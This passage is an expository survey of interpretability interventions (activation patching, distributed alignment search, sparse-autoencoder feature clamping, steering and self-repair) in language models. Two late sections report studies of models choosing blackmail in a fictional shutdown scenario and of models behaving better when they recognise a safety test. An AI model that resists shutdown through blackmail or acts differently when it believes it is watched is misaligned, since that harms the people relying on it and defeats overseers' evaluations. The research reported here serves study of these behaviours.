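Clamping to values copied from real text can also put a model in a state it never reaches by itself. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, and the pairs it takes on natural inputs fill a disc of radius 1. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). If an experimenter combines the first number from the first input with the second number from the second input, the result is (1, 1), which is about 1.41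 from the centre and so outside the disc, even though each number occurs on natural inputs. Such swaps always produce natural pairs only if every natural value of one number can occur with every natural value of the other.

### A patch through a dormant pathway

A layer may hold several pieces of information at once, so researchers often patch a single direction in activation space and leave the rest of the activation alone. Let a be the activation they copy from, b the one they change, and v a direction of length 1. Then

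patched activation = b + (v·a − v·b) v

Researchers can find v with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching along it produces the desired outputs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching along a direction can produce those outputs even though the network doesn't normally use that direction.

A two-neuron example shows how this can happen. The activations are (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B, and the output equals the second number. The first neuron differs between the prompts but has no effect on the next layer. The second is 0 on both prompts, but raising it would raise the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction causally disconnected and the second dormant.

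| What the experimenter copies from A into B | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| first neuron | (1, 0) | 0 |
| second neuron | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| both neurons | (1, 0) | 0 |
| the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

A's component along the diagonal is 1/√2 and B's is −1/√2, a difference of √2. Multiplying this difference by the diagonal's unit vector gives (1, 1), and adding that to B gives (0, 1), a state that neither prompt produces. The two prompts differ only in the first neuron, but the patch adds half of that difference to the second, where it changes the output.

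Makelov and colleagues found such a case in GPT-2 Small. The name movers rely on a signal about whether the repeated name comes first or second in the sentence, and the researchers used DAS to look for that signal in MLP layer 8. They scored each patch by how much of the model's preference for the correct name it removed, so 100% means none remained. Patching along the learned direction scored 46.7%, but patching the whole layer scored −8%, which means the preference grew slightly. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, the score fell to 13.5%, although patching along that part alone had no effect. A direction in the residual stream just after the layer scored 140.7%, and it still scored 127.5% without the part that the name movers don't use.

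MLP layers have plenty of room for such directions. This one has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues expect to find a misleading direction in almost any MLP layer that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream. They found one with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so the effect of such a direction can't be good evidence of what the layer learned.

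They also found directions in GPT-2 XL that change which city the model names for a landmark, and these too stopped working without their disconnected part. The same geometry may explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing the weights of a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

### Illusion or ordinary geometry

Makelov and colleagues called such directions an interpretability illusion, a label that the group that developed DAS rejected. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) first challenged the test of removing the disconnected part, using a toy network from Makelov's own paper. The network turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is x. The third number carries the signal, yet when Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of its direction,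 only 20% of the patch's effect remained. Patching from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 gave 1.8 instead of 5.

That calculation depends on leaving the remaining direction shorter than length 1. Restoring its length, as Makelov's code did, brings back the full effect, although Wu and colleagues write that it would make the loss even larger. It also brings back the full effect of the illusory direction, because in a network with a single output every direction leaves the same remainder, (0, 2, 1), once its disconnected part is removed. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works in GPT-2 Small, where up to 768 dimensions of the layer's activity affect the stream.

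Wu and colleagues object more generally that natural activations usually vary in some directions that later weights ignore, so a useful direction will often have a disconnected part. No set of axes is privileged, either. The two-neuron example can equally be described by its two diagonals, (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both differ between the prompts and affect the output, but in opposite directions, so copying the whole activation cancels the effects, while copying one diagonal reveals one of them. On this reading, the patch has separated two real signals.

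Makelov and colleagues had already considered this reading. They accept that whole components can oppose each other, as the negative name movers oppose the name movers, but they think it unlikely that pairs of strong signals cancel almost exactly in layer after layer. The result with random weights supports their view.

The two groups also disagree about how strong the evidence is. The patch in MLP layer 8 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and Wu and colleagues consider this a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share a task like this, and that three with the same effect would together change the answer reliably. Wu and colleagues' criticism of the landmark experiment is stronger. Each direction in that experiment was trained and evaluated on the same pair of facts, so the training may have found nothing more general than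 a way to produce the other answer.

Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2 Small and got the intended answer about 70% of the time in the residual stream after layer 8, but only 4% of the time in the MLP. Both groups therefore place the signal in the residual stream and doubt that this MLP supplies it. They still disagree, mostly about whether a direction like Makelov's counts as a discovery about the network. Such a direction shows one way to control the output, but not that the layer passes on the order of the names when nobody intervenes.

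### Harmless and harmful divergence

Grant and colleagues measured how far three common methods move activations from their natural range. The first adds the average difference between two groups of activations. The second replaces an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation using a small number of features. The third patches along directions found by DAS. The study used the earth mover's distance between altered and natural activations, which is the average distance the points in one set would have to move to match the other. For all three methods, this distance exceeded the baseline for natural activations. Even at the layer of Llama 3 8B where the distance was smallest, activations altered by the first method visibly diverged from natural ones.

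Clamping a model to a state it never reaches by itself doesn't always distort the results. If the next layer's weights map a change to zero, that layer's output stays the same. If later layers depend only on whether a number is positive, changing it from 2 to 5 is harmless even if 5 never occurs alongside the other values. But whether a change is harmless depends on the claim being tested. A change that cancels out in the sum of a layer's inputs would still mislead someone studying the separate terms.

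Grant and colleagues also constructed a harmful case. A small network receives four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and computes three units, setting any negative result to zero:

unit 1 = 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5

unit 2 = h₂ − 0.5

unit 3 = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The network assigns an input to class A if the units add up to more than zero, and otherwise to class B. The natural A states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the natural B states are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The experimenter subtracts the average B state from the average A state and adds the result, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each B state.

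| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first A state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| second A state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| either B state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first B state plus difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| second B state plus difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both B states now count as A, so the experiment seems to succeed. But the first state counts as A entirely through unit 3, which is inactive in every natural state. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway.

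A hidden pathway may also affect the output only in some contexts. One example extends the network with a third class, C, and a context signal that favours it. After the patch, the first B state still counts as A while the context signal is weak, but it becomes C once the signal passes 0.75, a level too low to produce C naturally. An experimenter who tested only weak signals would miss this change, and testing every possible context is impractical.

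To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a penalty called the counterfactual latent loss when training DAS. It pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations that have the values the patch is meant to produce. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training on the penalty alone reduced the distance between patched and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. The resulting directions also worked better on classes outside the training set. But the penalty reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and a small remaining divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. It also requires natural examples with the right combination of values.

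### Planting a wrong mechanism

In a real network, nobody knows which patches succeed through a hidden pathway, so methods for detecting such patches are hard to test. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by planting hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B. They added 24 units at a time and set each unit's threshold just above the strongest input it received on any benchmark prompt, so the units are inactive on all these prompts but can fire under an intervention. If a patch produces the intended answer, and the answer flips when the planted units are turned off, the patch succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

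The planted units affected the answer in one of four ways: directly, through one existing neuron, through 64 neurons, or through 128 neurons that each stayed within their natural range. The first three are visible in individual units. In the fourth, which Liu and Chen call in-range, only the combination of values is unnatural.

They ran about 1.4 million interventions on tasks such as choosing "he" or "she" after "The king from Paris said that". They scored each detector by how often it ranks a wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one; random guessing would score 0.5. The ranges below cover the averages for each model and task.

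| Detector | Visible pathways | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| distance from the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the natural spread in each direction | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Grant and colleagues' test, which adds the unnatural part of the patch to natural runs | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| unusual activity in later layers | 0.57–0.94 | 0.35–0.91 |
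| clamping later neurons to their natural ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| the same, after projecting later activity onto nearby natural activity | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did, so distance at the site of the patch was often worse than guessing at telling the two apart. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push can trigger a planted unit, whereas the natural mechanism often needs a larger push.

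Their own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, is the clamping test in the last two rows. It reruns the patched model with every later MLP neuron held within the range it has on natural prompts that lead to the same answer, and measures how much of the preference for that answer disappears. The high scores on visible pathways are partly built in, because these pathways push units out of the range that the test enforces. On the in-range pathways, which are a fairer test, projection raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on one of the two Qwen tasks, but on the other Qwen task the detector did no better than chance. Later layers may also compensate for the clamp, which would distort the measurement.

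Trained directions were especially likely to use the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task in models with visible pathways, 81 to 100% of its successes relied mainly on them. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, where the natural signal is strong, the share was at most about 7%. DAS seems to use whichever pathway is easier, so a high success rate alone is weak evidence that it found the natural one.

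Liu and Chen then looked for similar cases in models without planted units. For standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successes depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. They also barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. When they excluded only the most prominent direction of variation and the one DAS normally finds, none of its 2,232 successes in Pythia-6.9B depended on out-of-range neurons, but 49 of 154 did in Qwen2.5-7B on subject-verb agreement. The Pythia result fits Wu and colleagues' view that these patches often exploit a genuine signal spread over many directions. But it doesn't show how common hidden pathways are, because the same check caught at most 2.6% of the successes that relied on planted in-range pathways.

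### Better substitutes and their costs

The choice of substitute also affects how important a component appears. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways an ablation does damage. Deletion removes information about the current text, while spoofing inserts false information, which makes the model process the text as if it were a different one or puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. Only the damage from deletion shows how much the model relied on the component.

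Resampling uses outputs the component really produces, but it can still spoof. A name mover's output taken from a sentence about Anna will promote "Anna" in a sentence about Mary. A closely matched second prompt reduces such conflicts, but someone has to design suitable pairs for every task. Because the paired prompts share so much, the substitute may also still carry useful information about the original text.

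Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces the component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of loss(output with the component set to a, original output)

Li and Janson replace a component's output with the constant that gives the lowest average loss, which they find by gradient descent, usually starting from the component's mean. No substitute chosen independently of the text can do less damage on average. A random substitute's expected loss is the average of the losses from the constants it could take, and the best constant can't be worse than that average. Because the constant carries no information about the text, Li and Janson attribute any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation to spoofing.

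On Wang's task in GPT-2 Small, the loss under optimal ablation for the median component was 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 11.1% of that under zero ablation. By this measure, over four fifths of the damage from resampling a typical component was spoofing. The circuit that Wang's group had traced by hand also looked much better under optimal ablation, where the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower. With the other methods, a search found smaller circuits with losses 84 to 85% lower.

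Optimal ablation doesn't guarantee a natural state, because the component may never take the value a* by itself. Li and Janson also concede that every possible value may convey some information. The rest of the network can still respond to the ablation, so the procedure may select a constant that activates the backups, which would make a head with strong backups look even less important. The best constants also depend on which other components the experimenter ablates, and recomputing them for every circuit takes too much computation for a search that tests thousands of candidates.

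Another remedy is to move the altered activation back towards natural ones. In their three-unit example, Grant and colleagues projected the altered B states onto mixtures of the two natural A states. Neither projected state counted as A, so they concluded that the original effect had depended on leaving the natural region. But both projections land on (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), halfway between the A states, where the network's total is zero. Because the network doesn't classify that midpoint as A, the result can't show whether the difference vector captures what the network normally uses.

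More elaborate projections learn the shape of the natural region. Liu and Chen describe one that uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, trained on a language model's activations. It still evaluates an activation only at the site of the intervention, where distance poorly predicted hidden pathways.

Liu and Chen therefore trained DAS on GPT-2 Small with a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers. On the pronoun task with visible pathways, the share of successes that relied mainly on planted units fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they also barred DAS from the directions that carry the genuine signal, it still sometimes succeeded, and 92–100% of those successes relied on the planted units.

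## Clamped features and recovery in later text or further training

Patching copies a value that the model produced on another text. An experimenter can also choose a value by hand and hold one feature there while the model writes a whole answer. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) did this with Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. The model has time to recover over a whole answer because it reads its own earlier words as it writes new ones.

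### Setting one feature

The features come from a sparse autoencoder, whose encoder turns the residual stream x into a list of feature activities. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its activity and adds the results to approximate x. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes activity, so few features are active at once. Templeton's group trained three autoencoders on the model's middle layer, the largest with about 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average.

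The reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the stream, so as much as 35% could be missing. Passing the bare reconstruction to later layers would have disturbed the model before anyone clamped anything. The experimenters therefore kept the reconstruction error and added it back after changing the feature. If the feature's activity is f, its direction is d and the chosen value is c, the result is

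clamped x = x + (c − f) d

Later layers then run as usual on the clamped stream. The experimenters repeated this at every token, including those of the prompt.

Many experimenters instead use additive steering, which adds a fixed amount of d whatever the feature's activity. This isn't strictly a clamp, because the feature still rises and falls with its normal causes. Suppose a feature is at 0 on one token and 8 on another. Clamping it to 5 raises the first value and lowers the second, whereas adding 5 raises both, to 5 and 13. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) uses additive steering to avoid such reversals in the direction of change.

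Templeton's group expressed each clamp as a multiple of the feature's highest activity in the autoencoder's training data, and typically tried values from −10 to 10. The encoder never produces a negative activity, so a negative clamp pushes the stream in the direction opposite to d. Values within the natural range rarely had interesting effects, perhaps because related features are normally active together and the clamp changes only one of them. At about 100 times the maximum, the model usually produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

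### What the first clamps established

| Feature | Clamped to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | the model describes itself as the bridge |
| transit infrastructure | 5 | the model mentions a bridge when it otherwise wouldn't |
| errors in code | 3 | the model invents an error message for correct code |
| errors in code | −5 | the model predicts the output that faulty code would give without its bug |
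| addition | 5 | the model gives 3 as the output of code that multiplies 1 by 2 |

The experimenters labelled these features from texts where the features are active, but they clamped the bridge and transit features on texts where those features are inactive. The effects could therefore have differed from what the labels suggested. In the addition example, the model explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs, although the code in the prompt multiplies them.

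Clamping shows that a feature can produce a behaviour. It is weaker evidence of what the feature does at its natural strength, because the feature never reaches ten times its maximum activation without clamping. A feature's activity is also a poor guide to its importance. On two prompts, Templeton and colleagues compared how active each feature was with how much ablating it changed the output, and found a correlation of only 0.12.

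### The useful range and what else changes

The first examples were hand-picked demonstrations. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) steered 29 features of the same model, most of them related to social bias or politics, by factors from −20 to 20 and measured the effects with standard multiple-choice tests. For all 29 features, factors between −5 and 5 did relatively little damage to the model's general knowledge, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range. The Golden Gate clamp, at 10, was also outside it, but the study did not test that feature.

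Even within the useful range, clamping a feature could have effects outside that feature's topic. Moving a feature for discussions of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. Clamping a feature for anti-abortion views changed how often the model chose anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while clamping a feature about immigration changed it by only 3.9%. Raising a feature for "multiple perspectives" to 5, however, lowered the age-bias score by 17% without reducing accuracy on the bias test.

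Tests of general knowledge catch only some side effects. Goyal and Daumé distinguish between preserving a model's fluency and unrelated abilities, preserving behaviours closely related to the target, and preserving those related behaviours when the inputs change. An average score can hide side effects. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against social bias suppressed stereotypical answers in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated answers in fine-tuned models.

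Duan asked whether one can predict which features will have side effects. For 300 features in each of four models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-8B, he added the feature's direction at the last token of a text. He recorded how consistently this changed the logits across texts and how many features in a later layer changed. He then tried to predict these results from properties he could measure without intervening, such as how close the feature's direction is to those of other features and which features tend to be active with it.

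The correlation between the predicted and measured number of disturbed features was 0.38 in Gemma-2-2B and between 0.56 and 0.63 in the other models. Duan also used the predictions to pick features he expected to steer cleanly or messily, and tested both groups on new texts. Relative to the effect on the logits, steering the "clean" group disturbed 26% fewer features in Llama, 13% fewer in GPT-2 Small and 4% fewer in Gemma. In Pythia the difference was not significant, although the clean features acted more consistently. The method can therefore help narrow down candidates, but it can't establish that a feature is safe to steer. The best single predictor differed between models, so an experimenter would have to refit the method for each model.

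### A label that fits only part of the range

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found a feature in the small model Qwen3-1.7B that is most active when the model disclaims having thoughts or feelings. If the feature caused such disclaimers, adding more of it should produce more of them, or at least no fewer. They asked the model questions such as "Are you sentient?" while adding the feature's direction to the residual stream at different strengths. The residual stream's average vector length on their test prompts was about 1,577.

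| Amount added | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

At +500, the model often spoke in a contemplative voice about the nature of thought instead. However, only 12 of the 96 answers at this setting were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The usual checks for broken text look for single words repeated in a row, not repeated phrases, so they flagged none of these answers.

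In a cleaner example, adding −200 of a feature in Gemma-2-2B lowered the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97% to 61% and raised the share written as "we" from 6% to 100%, while the text stayed about as varied as before. So a feature's label can be right within its natural range and wrong outside it, though this may be uncommon. A screen of the 50 top-ranked features in Qwen found no other coherent switch in voice, partly because the text had usually broken down by the time the voice changed.

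They also pushed down three Qwen features, separately and together. Subtracting 500 of any one feature left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but subtracting 500 of all three made the model fill some answers with meaningless codes in place of ingredients or steps. These codes appeared in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the experimenters pushed the stream equally far in random directions. Five other sets of three features, matched for size, produced no such answers in 360 attempts, although they often damaged the text in other ways.

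Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that each feature can substitute for the others. The comparison with random directions is good evidence that these particular features matter. It is less certain that all three must be removed, because removing three at once is also a larger intervention. When the experimenters changed a single feature by about as much, 1 of 90 answers contained the codes. With so few cases, the difference from 7 of 72 could be partly chance. They also didn't measure whether the remaining features became more active, so the features may be redundant without compensating for the loss.

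### Recovering in the middle of an answer

Duan's measurements stop at the next token, so they would miss a recovery that begins fifty words later. Each token the model writes becomes part of its next input, so a late layer can affect an early one through the text, a feedback loop that a single pass lacks.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, studied how five models behave in this loop. They gave each model 38 requests for explanations while steering it at every generated token with a feature unrelated to the question. They adjusted the strength for each feature so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Another language model scored the attempts and counted a new one wherever the answer explicitly started again, for example with "wait, that's not right".

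In one case, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while steering it with a feature for body positions. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying, then said it had made a mistake and explained probability. The first attempt scored 0. The second scored 75 and included a stray reference to a law of optics.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 answers, and 3.8% of all its answers both restarted and improved. The other models, all smaller, improved in this way less than 1% of the time. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. Restarts were most common at strengths slightly below the calibrated one, since weak steering left little to correct and strong steering made the text too incoherent. These figures count only explicit corrections, so they miss cases where a model returns to the question without saying so.

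The model might restart because it detects the interference inside itself, or only because its text is off topic. To separate these explanations, the experimenters gave an unsteered model the openings of steered answers and let it continue them. It restarted 7 to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with half under steering. So reading the off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, and steering makes restarts less likely.

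It is harder to explain how the model stays on topic afterwards, while the steering continues. The experimenters took 447 successful corrections and compared three steered texts, scoring only how relevant each was to the question:

| Steered text | Average score |
|---|---|
| written from the start of the answer | 8.7 |
| written after an on-topic passage of matched length | 30.4 |
| the model's own text after its correction | 54.5 |

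An on-topic passage therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the rest could come from the wording of the correction or from an internal mechanism that resists the steering. But the comparison probably exaggerates the remainder. They selected the 447 corrections because the answer improved, so the model's own text was bound to score fairly well, while the continuations in the second row were not selected this way.

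There is some direct evidence that internal features contribute to the restarts. The experimenters found 26 features whose activity differed between answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one. Clamping all 26 to zero during steering lowered the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, while ablating random features of similar activity did not lower the rate of successful corrections. However, most restarts still occurred with the 26 features clamped. About half of these features are more active on off-topic text and half are less active, so they don't look like a single detector.

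The effect increased when the experimenters told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. With this instruction, the model restarted in 31.7% of answers.

### Deleted thoughts that come back

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and an experimenter can delete a step from it much as they might ablate an attention head. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, did this in a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut it down. They took chains of thought that ended in blackmail from four models, cut each one just before a chosen sentence and had the model continue from there 100 times.

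The deleted idea often reappeared later, which isn't surprising because the scenario and the earlier reasoning that led to it were still there. Deleting a sentence once doesn't clamp the idea, because nothing keeps it from returning. The experimenters therefore looked for the new sentence closest in meaning to the deleted one. If it was close enough, they cut the text again at that point and resampled, repeating this until the idea no longer appeared. The number of rounds measures how resilient the idea is. Statements about self-preservation were the least resilient, disappearing after about one to four rounds.

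The experimenters then compared the models' behavior in runs where the idea never came back with their behavior when it was present. Self-preservation statements had almost no effect on whether the models chose blackmail or a milder response, but sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. With a single deletion, all types of sentence had looked about equally important.

But keeping only the runs in which an idea never returns is selection, not an intervention in Pearl's sense. A run that is already heading towards a polite email won't contain a blackmail plan, so plans would seem influential even if they only recorded a decision the model had already made. The result for self-preservation is more convincing, because this bias would tend to exaggerate an effect, and almost none appeared. However, that result covers only what the models wrote, and a motive could influence them without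 appearing in the text.

Macar and colleagues inserted expressions of doubt or ethical concern into the models' written reasoning to discourage blackmail. Sentences written by hand or taken from another context changed the outcome little, while sentences the same model had produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. The models carried on as if nothing had been inserted after 24.5% of the handwritten sentences but only 11.4% of their own. An experimenter who used only handwritten edits might therefore conclude that the written reasoning hardly matters.

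After an influence is removed, the text a model wrote under it can also continue to affect the model's answer. In another experiment, a model answered multiple-choice questions that came with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion. The experimenters chose 40 chains of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and copied progressively longer opening passages from each into a prompt without the hint. The model gave the hinted answer more often as the passages got longer, and the increase was usually gradual. The same could happen when an experimenter releases a clamp halfway through an answer, since the model can still read what it wrote under the clamp.

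### Relearning what was removed

Further training can also restore what an experimenter removed, because it changes the weights. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024), Lo, Cohen and Barez deleted the neurons most closely associated with a concept and then retrained the model, which quickly regained its performance. The concept reappeared partly in earlier layers and partly in neurons that already responded to similar meanings.

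Recovery through retraining resembles the slow compensation in living neurons more than self-repair within a single pass does, because the remaining parts themselves change. But the cause is different: retraining rewards the model for the ability it has lost, so the recovery doesn't show that the model detects a missing part or would replace it without that reward. It does show that we can infer little from a successful ablation about how long the removal will last if someone continues to train the model.

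McKenzie and colleagues instead used training to try to improve a model's recovery from steering. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on invented answers that start off topic, admit the mistake and then address the question. The larger the share of such answers in the training data, the more often the model restarted its answer under steering, but the proportion of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same. The model may have learned to say that it was correcting itself without getting better at it, or the continuing steering may have limited how good any correction could be. They did not steer the model during training, and doing so might have given a different result.

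### Suppressing awareness of a test

Developers have begun to use such interventions in safety testing, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report Anthropic published with the model in 2025, describes suppressing internal representations related to being tested and then measuring behaviour again. Misaligned behaviour became more common in some of the tests.

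Such a result is hard to interpret if the suppression is partial. Suppose a model recognizes 80% of tests and never misbehaves in them, but misbehaves in 10% of the tests it doesn't recognize. Testing without suppression would then find misbehaviour in 2% of cases. Complete suppression would reveal the true rate of 10%, but suppression that worked in only half of the recognized tests would give 6%, and the developer would underestimate how often the model misbehaves.

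Side effects can produce the same figure. If awareness makes no difference and the model misbehaves in 2% of cases, an intervention that also makes it less cautious could raise the rate to 6%. The developer would then wrongly conclude that the model had been behaving well only because it recognized the test. Pushing the stream equally far in random directions would help rule out general damage, but it wouldn't rule out a feature that represents both being tested and being careful, much as the gender-bias feature also affected age bias.

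If the rate doesn't change, awareness may be irrelevant, or the model may have inferred again that it is being tested. The clues are still in the prompt, and the model can return to them at any point in a long answer, much as the deleted thoughts reappeared in the blackmail scenario. McKenzie's group has not tested whether models resist steering of evaluation awareness. A developer can check whether the model's later text still mentions a possible test, but the absence of any mention wouldn't prove that the suppression had worked.

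## Whether self-repair is a response or an opposition already present

The self-repair that McGrath's group measured could be backup, in which a later component replaces part of the deleted component's contribution, or erasure, in which a later component was already counteracting the deleted one and now has less to counteract.

The system with output a + b shows why a deletion can't distinguish a response from an opposition already present. The table gives b under three possible rules, where a is normally 1.

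| Value of a | Opponent: b = −0.7a | Graded backup: b = 0.7(1 − a) | Switch: b = 0.7 once a is below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.42 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 0 (deleted) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Deleting a raises b by 0.7 under every rule, so the measured self-repair is the same. Measuring b before the deletion identifies the opponent, as with McGrath's toy circuits. Setting a to 0.6 identifies the switch, because only the switch leaves b unchanged at that value. Intermediate values can't separate the opponent from the graded backup, because b rises at the same rate in both as a falls. The graded backup, 0.7(1 − a), equals 0.7 − 0.7a, which is the opponent plus a constant.

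Neurons provide examples of both. The potassium currents that shrank in the poisoned Purkinje neurons were an opposition already present, while the Krüppel gene, which fly neurons switch on when they lack the Shal protein, is closer to a backup response.

### A head that suppresses repetition

The best-understood opposing component in a language model is head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small, one of the two negative name movers in Wang's circuit. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that on ordinary text, if earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again, and lowering its logit makes "war" more likely.

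Much of the evidence comes from the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. For 95.7%, when the model predicts a token, the head attends to that token more than to any other. McDougall's group also removed everything the head does except this mechanism, and the head kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions for web text.

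A head like this produces self-repair without detecting any damage. When the name movers promote "Mary", head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. Without the name movers, there is less of a prediction to suppress, so the head lowers the logit less.

To find out how much of the repair works this way, McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers and measured how much each later head's contribution to the score rose. The two negative name movers accounted for 39% of the total rise. Much of the rest came from heads that hadn't been strongly negative beforehand. These backup heads raise the logit of whatever name they attend to, but they attend less to a name when the name movers copy it. Removing the name movers therefore makes the backup heads copy the name more.

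It is less clear what holds the backup heads back. For most of them, editing their input to remove the part of the name movers' output that predicts the name made little difference, although that part was the obvious candidate.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues make the much broader claim that self-repair is explained entirely by opposition that was present before the ablation. They tested this by changing a signal by a controlled amount instead of deleting it.

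They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral) whether short factual statements were true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. The score was the average logit of the right answer's tokens minus the average logit of the wrong answer's tokens.

In each model, one or two neurons, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core, accounted for over half of this score. Setting these neurons to their values on the partner statement reduced the score by 53 to 57%.

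The dose measures how far an experimenter has moved a core neuron, relative to the natural difference between the two statements. Let m be the midpoint of the neuron's activations on the pair, and let Δ be its activation on the partner minus its activation on the original. Setting the neuron to a value v then gives the dose

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Suppose the neuron's activation is 6 on the original statement and 2 on the partner. Then the midpoint m is 4 and Δ is −4. Leaving the neuron at 6 gives 2(4 − 6)/(−4) = +1. Setting it to 4 gives 0, which removes the difference between the statements. Setting it to 2 gives −1, which reverses the difference. The second pair in the table has the same midpoint but a smaller contrast.

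| Value written into the neuron | Dose if the pair is 6 and 2 | Dose if the pair is 4.5 and 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| its original value | +1 | +1 |
| the midpoint, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| the partner's value | −1 | −1 |
| an average over many texts, say 3 | −0.5 | −2 |
| zero | −2 | −8 |

Zero ablation and mean ablation therefore give different doses on different pairs, and either can push the neuron well past its value on the partner. In the four models, mean ablation produced doses as large as 5.1 in magnitude. Resampling from a matched set of statements has two possible results, with roughly equal probability. A substitute from another true statement leaves the dose near +1, so it removes almost nothing, while one from a false statement gives a dose of about −1.

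The name movers in GPT-2 Small have the same problem. Mean ablation gives both head 9.6 and head 9.9 a median dose of about zero, as hoped, but the dose falls outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% of prompt pairs for head 9.6, compared with 8% for head 9.9. Some of the variation in self-repair from prompt to prompt may therefore reflect differences in how much of the signal was removed.

### Measuring one part while another is clamped

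To see how a later component responds to the dose, Ahmad and colleagues nest one intervention inside another:

1. They clamp the core at the chosen dose and record the score.
2. They keep that clamp and also give the later component the value it takes on the partner statement, where they have clamped the core at the mirror-image dose.
3. They subtract the second score from the first.

The result, E, is the later component's contribution, measured as a total effect. The component supports the right answer if E is positive and opposes it if E is negative. Both runs have the same clamped core, so the damage from that clamp cancels out.

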